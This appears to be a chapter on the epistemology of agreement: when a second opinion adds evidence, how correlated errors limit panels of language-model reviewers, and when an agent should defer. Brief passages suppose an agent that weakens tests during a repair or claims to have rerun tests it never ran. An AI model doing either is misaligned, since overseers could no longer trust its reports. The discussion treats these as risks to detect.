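Jennifer Lackey also rejects the principle. She distinguishes people who rely on a source autonomously, by judging its reliability and watching for contrary evidence, from people who parrot it. If Chad checked Beth's work before copying it, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, Lackey thinks his agreement gives the cheating student some extra reason to trust Beth's answer. If he copied blindly, his agreement gives none, but Lackey doesn't need the principle to explain this. She takes the principle to cover only equals, and someone who would copy anything is not Beth's equal as a thinker.

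### Agreement that could be predicted

Barnett replies that this depends on what "equal" means. A blind copier is less rational than Beth but as accurate, since they give the same answers. Anyone who, like Elga, counts equally accurate people as equals still needs the principle to explain why Chad's agreement adds no evidence.

Barnett's main counterexample avoids the question of what makes people equals. Suppose there are two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Both are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn uses the head method and judges a passing chicken to be female. Millions of other people use the strut method and judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should give each answer a 50% chance. Because the methods are equally reliable, the head method alone is wrong about as often as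 the strut method alone, and nothing indicates which one has failed here.

The millions may never have met, and each may have discovered the strut method alone. They are also as rational and as accurate as Dawn, so Lackey can't dismiss them as merely repeating what others say. Without Dawn, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million people used the strut method. Opinions can therefore depend on one another without copying or contact, if people reach them by the same method.

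Barnett concludes that one opinion depends on another to the extent that an observer could have predicted it from the other. Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's if someone who knows Beth's opinion but not Chad's can rationally be certain that Chad will agree with her. In that case, their agreement is no more evidence than Beth's opinion alone.

This explains Lackey's cases without giving up the principle. If Chad checks Beth's answers but the student knows he never changes them, his agreement is certain in advance and adds no evidence. Suppose instead that Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a correct answer, and that Beth is right 5/6 of the time. They agree on a right answer in 10/12 of cases and on a wrong one in 1/12, so an answer they share is right 10 times out of 11. Chad's agreement therefore raises the student's confidence from 83% to 91%.

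Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answer after checking only whether she is generally reliable. If the student doesn't yet know the result of that check, Chad's agreement is extra evidence for the answer. Once the student knows that Chad judged Beth reliable, his copied answer adds nothing. The student would have just as much evidence if Chad had made that judgment but missed the exam.

An unpredictable opinion can also be worthless. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die. If it shows a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. His agreement with her isn't certain, and he is right more often than not, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns only whether the die showed a six from his. Similarly, a student who always adopts the majority answer of three friends may be more accurate than any of them, but adds nothing for someone who has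 seen all three answers. An agent that only counts other agents' votes also adds nothing to those votes, so it should not get a vote itself.

On Barnett's account, two opinions are completely independent if, once you know the truth, knowing one opinion doesn't help you predict the other. Two students, Beth and Chad, will often agree because both are good at logic, and this doesn't make their opinions dependent. Their opinions would be dependent if they had both learned from a teacher who explained some topics badly, because Beth getting a question wrong would then make Chad more likely to get it wrong too.

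Partial dependence can be put in numbers for a yes-or-no question. Suppose that two senders are each right 5/6 of the time, and let *b* be the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong. Both are wrong in *b*/6 of all cases. The second alone is wrong in (1 − *b*)/6, which leaves (4 + *b*)/6 in which both are right. The chance that an answer they share is right is therefore

(4 + *b*) / (4 + 2*b*).

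| Chance that the second is wrong when the first is | Chance that a shared answer is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | Chad always copies Beth |
| 80% | 86% | Chad usually copies Beth |
| 50% | 90% | Chad sometimes copies Beth |
| 17% | 96% | Complete independence |
| 0% | 100% | They never make the same mistake |

The last row describes people whose skills complement each other so that at least one of them is always right. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent thinkers. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore look for one that is good at what the first does badly, even if it is no more accurate overall.

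These figures hold each sender's accuracy fixed, but influence can change it. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, gives the example of Jill, who shows Iris an argument that Iris had not thought of but can judge for herself. Their opinions become less independent, but both may become more accurate. Wright also finds a flaw in Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. Dellsén assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must be on false claims. Assuming instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim would reverse the result. So to judge how much a panel's agreement is worth, a developer needs to know how often its members agree on false claims, as well as how often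 they agree overall.

### Five pairs of agreeing agents

Suppose one agent reviews the checkout repair and reports that it is correct, and a second agent agrees. The second opinion's value depends on how likely the second agent would have been to object if the first had been wrong.

If the second reviewer is another run of the same model with the same brief, the two runs differ mainly because the software chooses words partly at random. The second run can catch a slip, such as a skipped line, because it probably won't skip the same one. But if the model misunderstands how the payment library treats expired codes, both runs will probably approve the same faulty repair. Wright likens ten identical experts who decide separately to one expert checking the same evidence ten times.

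*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models will have different error rates, but Barnett's account would predict this pattern. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests that a model may consistently favour one wrong answer to a particular question. More runs would then show more clearly which answer the model favours, but wouldn't make that answer more likely to be true.

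Agreement from a second run is still weak evidence that an answer is right. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, answers with more agreement were more often right, though the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options, so shuffling the options between runs should make the second run slightly more informative.

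A developer might further train, or fine-tune, two copies of the same base model, perhaps one to write code and the other to find security faults. If the base model learned an outdated description of the payment library, both copies probably still have it, so their agreement about the library is worth little more than one opinion. If only the coding copy learned to approve repairs too readily, the security copy may well object. Their agreement is therefore worth more when the likely mistake comes from fine-tuning. Barnett similarly holds that dependence is a property of particular opinions, not of the people who hold them. Telling one model to act as a coder and then as a security expert gives less independence, because both roles use exactly the same model.

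Two models from different companies that have never exchanged a message have probably still been trained on many of the same websites. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat two experts as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third party even when they don't influence each other. His objection applies even more strongly to models trained on the same forum post about expired codes.

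Agreement between agents that have read the same source can still be extra evidence. Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with two experts who accept a claim after reading the same new book. On this view, the two experts support the claim better than one would, because either could have used their own knowledge to reject it. Models from different companies also differ in the rest of their training, so one may reject a bad source that the other accepts.

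*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared agreement between different companies' models with agreement between runs of one model, as ways to pick the right answer from twelve attempts by a Qwen model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies was right 56.7% of the time, the best possible score with those attempts. On graduate-level science questions the panel's lead was only 2.6 points, which could be chance. The mathematics answers were whole numbers, so two models that were wrong could easily give different answers, but a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. For the same reason, agreement on which line of code causes a crash is better evidence than agreement that a repair is correct. Ding also found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong science answers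 more often than chance would explain, at least for the two smaller Claude models tested. An orchestrator should give a second company's model more weight than a second run of the same model, but less than a full independent vote, and measured error correlations can show how much less.

If the second model has read the first one's answer, the orchestrator should estimate how often it would have agreed with a wrong answer. Suppose the second model accepts 95% of the right answers it reads and 85% of the wrong ones. If the first model is right 5/6 of the time, the second one's agreement raises the orchestrator's confidence only from 83% to 85%. Disagreement from a model that agrees this readily is much more informative, and would lower the figure to about 63%.

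The value of agreement may also depend on how the first answer is worded. Barnett describes a version of Chad who copies Beth whenever she notes that she is 90% confident, and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement is then extra evidence only for her less confident answers. A second model might likewise accept a firm report without question but examine a hesitant one. Reading the first reviewer's reasons may still help the second model reach a better answer, as Jill's argument helped Iris. The orchestrator can get both independent evidence and this help by recording the second model's own answer before showing it the first reviewer's.

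**A model that has rerun the test.** Suppose the first agent reports that all tests pass, and the second reruns them and reports the same. This agreement can be very strong evidence even if both agents are the same model, because the result depends on the code and not on what either agent believes about it. If the second agent confirms 98% of true passes and only 5% of false ones, the orchestrator's confidence that the tests pass rises from 83% to 99%. But if the second agent only read the first report and wrote that it had rerun the tests, it is no better than the previous reviewer, so the orchestrator should ask for the test output or get it directly.

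The rerun adds much less support to the claim that the checkout works. Both agents used the same tests, so both will miss a failure in any case the tests don't cover. If the first agent weakened the tests during the repair, the second will get the same misleading pass. Running the original tests would expose that change, and entering an expired discount code in the shop would check for the crash without relying on the tests.

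## How often different models make the same mistakes

When two agents approve the same checkout repair, their agreement is strong evidence only if the second would probably have rejected a bad repair that the first approved. Several research groups have measured how often language models fail on the same items. For comparison, Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem gives the accuracy a panel would have if its members made mistakes independently.

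### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options that a group settles by majority vote. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*. Given the right answer, the voters are also independent of one another. For an odd number of voters *n*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p<sup>i</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, adding up every *i* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

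where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. With voters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%. If *p* is below one half, a larger group does worse. Nine voters who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority only 27% of the time.

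In *Jury Theorems*, a separate survey, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the jury theorem's main metaphysical assumption. That assumption is easy to accept when the question is whether all tests pass, but it is much harder to accept that reviewers judge independently. If every reviewer relies on the same outdated page about the payment library, adding reviewers only makes the majority more likely to repeat what the page implies.

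### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes measures how far a panel of judges is from being independent. Each judge scores 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right, and φ is the correlation between two judges' scores, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items.

If each record has variance σ², the average of *k* judges' records has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*. The average of *n* independent records has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

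*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges would hardly help, because this number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The formula comes from survey statistics and assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. It measures how much averaging reduces random variation, so the result doesn't mean that the nine judges are exactly as accurate as two independent ones.

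### Nine judges from seven companies

The figure of 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli took 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, though AlphaNLI instead asks which of two hypotheses is better. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, asks which of two responses to a user is better.

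To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli first measured each judge's pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty based on how much the human labellers disagreed. Kohli then simulated the nine votes 10,000 times per item, drawing each vote separately from that judge's error pattern.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
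| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Gap to independent voting, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The panel was more accurate than its typical member. On MNLI, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the nine judges averaged 67.5%. But a developer who knew which judge was best could have used it alone, and it would have been only slightly less accurate than the panel on MNLI and more accurate on the other three datasets. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

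All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). An orchestrator that treated nine matching verdicts as settled would therefore be wrong about one time in eleven. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimity was still useful, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below a plain majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI. A third method, which also used the measured correlations between judges, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

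Kohli estimates that human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. The comparison favours the humans because it includes ten humans but only nine models, and because the answer key is the human group's own majority opinion, so most of them can hardly ever be wrong on the same question.

Some of the models' errors are also debatable because the answer key itself is open to question. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. On 22 of those 51 items, fewer than half of the human labellers had chosen the answer marked correct. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

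### When two models accept the same false claim

An orchestrator often has just two opinions, one from the subagent that did the work and one from a reviewer. In that case it matters most how often both accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The covariance of two errors is the chance that both occur minus *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, and an error that occurs with probability *p* has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The rate of false agreement is therefore

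*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))√(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Suppose one reviewer approves 10% of faulty repairs and another approves 5%. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same faulty repair 0.5% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.5%, which is five times as many. The maximum is 5%, which would occur if the first reviewer also approved every faulty repair that the second approved.

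This changes how much two approvals should raise the orchestrator's confidence in a repair. For simplicity, this example assumes that both reviewers approve every good repair. An approval from the better reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20. If the reviewers' errors were independent, approvals from both would have a ratio of 200. With a correlation of 0.3, the ratio is only about 41, so the weaker reviewer's approval doubles the odds that the repair is good instead of multiplying them by ten.

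Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge, by asking models about pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error.

The share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one is a minimum for the rate of false agreement. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models jointly accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the 4 where both models consistently said the opposite of the truth. No further check of this kind could find those 4, because the answers look the same as those from two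 models that are right. A developer could apply the check to AI reviewers by asking each one, in separate questions, whether a repair handles expired codes and whether it fails on them. A low score would not show that the reviewers rarely share errors, because their answers could be consistent and still wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They asked each model whether a claim was true and measured the probability it gave to answering "yes". They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the claim was true. When both methods accepted the same number of claims, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by their probes. The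 probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the improvement came entirely from the probes being more accurate.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%). Rates of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families doesn't help much in predicting whether they will catch each other's mistakes.

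### Surveys of hundreds of models

The largest survey is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For the questions that two models both got wrong, it measured how often they had picked the same wrong option, which is a different measure from Kohli's φ. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

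After adjusting for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades others by comparing their answers with its own overrates weaker models, because it marks shared mistakes as correct.

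Models shared mistakes even more often in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

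Models also tend to make the same errors when they estimate numbers, with no answer options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Repeated runs of one model scattered independently around that model's average for each question, so averaging several runs removes the scatter. But the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83 with one another, or about 0.65 when a few extreme quantities counted for less. On one set of questions, averaging across the 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, though it would have reduced it almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

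Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports equally high correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

These figures are much weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they look. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so the same outcome is part of both forecasters' errors. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters toss separate coins for every question, answering 25% on heads and 75% on tails. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.80. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which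 is a better sign of a common mistake.

When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure is about twice what the models' individual habits would produce, although the Opus result could be due to chance. Each model mostly repeated these shared wrong answers across runs, so asking it several times would not have exposed them.

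Agreement was also a worse sign of a correct answer in the most consistent models. GPT-4.1's runs agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answers were right on 48% of the science questions, compared with 52% for mini. Ding found agreement more useful for deciding when to stop running the model. Stopping once the runs reached a consensus used 60% fewer runs with no loss of accuracy.

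### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model in a panel is wrong about a question, no method of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β. The accuracy of a vote, or of a program that picks one model for each question, can't exceed 1 − β. This limit doesn't apply to an orchestrator that gets its answer another way, such as by running code.

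Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal β. Take two tests of four questions each, answered by three models:

| Question | Models that fail on test A | Models that fail on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | only 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | only 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | only 3 |

On both tests, each model fails half the questions and each pair of models shares exactly one failure, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. But β is zero on test A and 25% on test B. Test A therefore has the higher ceiling, yet a majority vote gets only one question right on it, compared with three on test B. So a high ceiling doesn't guarantee that voting will get near it.

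Chen measured β with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released by June 2026. On 330 competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, but choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would fail on only 2.1% of problems. That prediction was probably too low by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.4, a wide range because it rests on just 17 problems.

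Chen attributes this to a few questions that all models fail. Let π be the share of such questions, and let each model fail independently on a fraction α of the rest. The share of questions that all *m* models fail is then β = π + (1 − π)α<sup>*m*</sup>. If π is 5% and α is 30%, three models all fail on 7.6% of questions and ten models on 5.0%, and adding a hundred more would change almost nothing.

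How often all models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. On 130 graduate-level science questions with four options, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on the same 10. With options to choose from, some model in a large pool will usually guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide how often all models lack the answer. Five language models graded the written answers, and they may have shared mistakes of their own. But Chen also found that 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems, which were scored by running the code.

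An orchestrator's questions are usually open-ended rather than multiple choice, so cases where every model is wrong may be more common in its work than most benchmarks suggest. These failures may also be easier to notice, because the models can give different wrong answers.

Choosing the right model for each question was also very hard. Chen tested four programs for doing this on a mixed set of easier questions. The best one achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could have been luck. GPT-5-mini, given a description of every model's strengths, picked the same model every time, the one that was best overall.

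### Why models share mistakes

Some questions are harder than others for every model, and this alone makes errors coincide. If an orchestrator can't tell which questions are hard, agreement between models is still weaker evidence for it, because the philosophical account of dependence in terms of prediction doesn't require the models to have influenced each other. The cause of the shared errors does affect what a developer can do about them.

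The first explanation Spiro lists is that the models all learned from some of the same text, which fits the high correlations between models from different companies. In the forecasting study, the models were too optimistic on much the same topics as people had been before ChatGPT's release. This suggests that the models learned a human bias, but the comparison covers only five topics.

Similar post-training could have the same effect. Companies fine-tune models on human judgements of which answers are helpful, and this may push different models towards the same confident answers. Ding's finding that the most consistent models are no more accurate is compatible with this, but a proper test would compare models before and after post-training, which neither Ding nor Spiro did. Models from the same company agree modestly more often, but they share both training text and fine-tuning, so either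 could be the cause.

Wrong answer keys also create apparent shared mistakes, and these make up a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. Suppose 2% of a test's questions have the wrong key and models are marked down on all of them. For a model that errs on 30% of the sound questions, faulty keys account for about 6% of its recorded errors. For a model that errs on 5%, they account for about 29%. Two excellent models would then seem to share many mistakes on questions they had both answered correctly. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among accurate models. One of Ding's questions is probably an example, since the key lists B and all four models answered D.

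Faulty answer keys are probably not the main cause of these shared mistakes. An audit for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* marked 5.5% of the questions as doubtful, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues still found correlations of about 0.3 on simple factual statements with almost no labeling mistakes.

Another flaw of multiple-choice tests is that the letter of the correct answer can affect which questions models get right or wrong together. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models on 500 questions and looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what differences in overall skill would produce. Such a group might point to a piece of knowledge that some models lack, but the questions in the main group had the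 same correct letter. When Ali moved the options to new letters and asked again, questions whose correct answer moved from B to C also moved to the group for C.

Much of this came from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose option A 81% of the time. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got the question right with the options in all four positions, little structure remained. Most of what remained seemed to come from two pairs of near-identical models, one of which was Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

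Ali's result suggests that shared errors don't always come from shared ignorance, but it doesn't fully account for the other findings. Ali excluded the effect of overall skill and difficulty, which the correlations in other studies include. Kohli's panel also still had 2.15 effective votes with the order of the labels reversed, and Chen's mathematics and programming problems had no answer letters.

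### What lowers correlation and what accuracy buys

Kohli calculates that halving φ to 0.20 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes. None of the simple methods in the study came close to that number. Rewording the prompt or making the judges' answers more random gave between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same errors. Using only the best judge from each company gave 1.93. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

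Choosing judges by their measured correlations works better. An average panel of three had 1.69 effective votes, but the best panel of three had 1.95, as many as an average panel of five. The best panel of five had 2.17, about the same as all nine judges. These panels were identified as the best in hindsight, so a developer should expect slightly fewer effective votes on new tasks. Choosing by a general measure of diversity is less promising. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that the 200 most diverse panels gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than equally capable panels, a difference that could be due to chance.

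Developers can also avoid making errors more correlated. When Ali gave one model the same random seed or the same worked examples for a whole batch of questions, its answers tended to be right or wrong together, and Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters in the examples. Ali detected no such effect in any of twelve runs with separate seeds. An orchestrator that sends all its reviewers the same brief with the same examples may be making their mistakes more alike in a similar way.

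Lower correlation between models' mistakes helps little if it comes from using weaker models. Chen examined all 455 panels of three models from a pool of 15. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were similarly accurate, three different ones beat three runs of the best one by 2.7 points on average.

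Making reviewers more accurate often reduces false agreement more than making their errors less correlated. In the example with two reviewers, halving the correlation from 0.3 to 0.15 would lower false agreement from 2.5% to 1.5%. Halving both error rates instead, to 5% and 2.5%, would lower it to 1.1%. More accurate models may have more correlated errors, but if the correlation rose to 0.4, false agreement would still be only 1.5%. Even if the other reviewer made every error that the better one made, the rate would be 2.5%, the same as before the error rates were halved.

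A developer can measure false agreement directly by giving both reviewers repairs known to be faulty and counting how many they both approve. This takes more cases than measuring one reviewer. If the true rate were 2.5%, 200 faulty repairs would produce about five joint approvals, and five is compatible with any rate from about 0.8% to 5.7%.

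## When an agent should give up its own answer

Suppose the orchestrator reads the checkout repair itself and concludes that it is faulty, but six reviewing agents then approve it. Even after discounting their approvals because the reviewers may share mistakes, the orchestrator has to decide how much its own conclusion should count, and whether to give it up altogether.

### Deferring, averaging and conforming

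Suppose an orchestrator is 40% confident that a repair works, and a reviewer is 90% confident. The orchestrator ends up at 90% if it defers to the reviewer and at 65% if it averages the two opinions.

Averaging two agents' confidence goes wrong when they have different evidence. Suppose both start at 50%, and each becomes 80% confident after running a separate set of tests. Their average is 80%. But each set of tests multiplied the odds by four, so if the sets are independent, together they should raise confidence to 94%. Averaging makes more sense when two agents have read the same code and judged it differently.

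Researchers count a language model as conforming when it answers correctly alone but then switches to its peers' wrong answer, whatever its reason for switching. A model that sensibly defers to good peers will do this whenever those peers happen to be wrong, so a high conformity rate doesn't prove bad judgement.

It also doesn't prove that the model's belief changed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave four open models statements with an unstated middle step, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou looked for the middle step (here, Spain) using a tool that translates internal activity into words.

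Models that had switched to the peers' answer often still represented the original middle step. It appeared among the tool's top 100 words more often than an unrelated control did, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in a Gemma model, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The switched models also represented the middle step behind the peers' answer. Ni and Zou call the original step a represented premise rather than a belief, which is fair because such a tool can't establish what a model believes. Still, when every agent in a debate ends up writing "Rome", fewer of them may have been persuaded than it seems.

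### Two views on disagreement between equals

Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly hold the best-known opposing views on what someone should do when an equally good judge disagrees with them. On Elga's equal weight view, the orchestrator should ask what chance it would have given itself, before looking at the code, of being right if it and this reviewer disagreed in circumstances like these. For two equally good judges, that chance is 50%, so the orchestrator should now be 50% confident in its own answer.

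Elga argues that anything else would let people rate their own judgment above others' without evidence. Suppose the orchestrator and the reviewer disagree about ten repairs, and the orchestrator sides with itself each time. It could then count itself right ten times and the reviewer wrong ten times, and conclude that it was the better judge without having checked any of the repairs.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two started with. If the orchestrator read the code correctly and the reviewer misread it, the code still supports the orchestrator's conclusion. Yet under that view both should move to 50%, so the orchestrator gains nothing from having read the code correctly. Kelly first argued that whoever responded correctly to the evidence may stand by their answer. He later gave the other person's opinion some weight alongside the original evidence.

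Kelly's advice is hard to follow because an agent that misread the code will also think it read it correctly. Elga's rule is easier to follow because a developer can measure in advance how often each agent is right when they disagree. The rule can also account for obvious mistakes. If the reviewer approves changes to a file that isn't in the project, the orchestrator can ask how often a reviewer that does that is right.

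### Total Trust

Elga and Kelly disagree about equals. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask what it takes to defer to someone who is better. The usual rule, which philosophers call Reflection, is to adopt whatever opinions the expert turns out to have:

π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ,

where π stands for the receiver's probabilities, *P* for the expert's, whatever they are, and ρ for one particular set of them.

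This rule fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a security agent's opinions are the best available, but the agent is only 70% sure of that. If the orchestrator assumes they are the best, it must be certain of that under the assumption. It therefore disagrees with the agent on this point and can't adopt all of its opinions.

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's opinions settle it. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

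E<sub>π</sub>(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Here *X* is any quantity, such as the number of failing tests, E(*X*) is the expert's estimate of it, and E<sub>π</sub> is the receiver's. If the receiver learns only that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, the receiver's estimate should also be at least *t*. For example, if it learns only that the expert is at least 80% confident in a yes-or-no claim, it should be at least 80% confident too.

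Hardly anyone deserves this deference on every subject. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues therefore also define a local version, which covers only quantities determined by the answer to one question. An orchestrator can defer to the security agent about whether the repair opens a security hole and ignore its opinion on whether the discount is correct.

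Local deference doesn't require copying the expert's numbers. In the following example, adapted from one of theirs, the four cases are equally likely and the orchestrator can't tell them apart.

| Case | The repair | The agent's confidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | 100% |
| 2 | works | 60% |
| 3 | is faulty | 60% |
| 4 | is faulty | 0% |

When the agent is exactly 60% confident, the repair works only half the time, so the orchestrator shouldn't adopt 60% as its own confidence. But the repair works in two of the three cases where the agent is at least 60% confident, and in one of the three where it is at most 60% confident, so Total Trust holds for this question.

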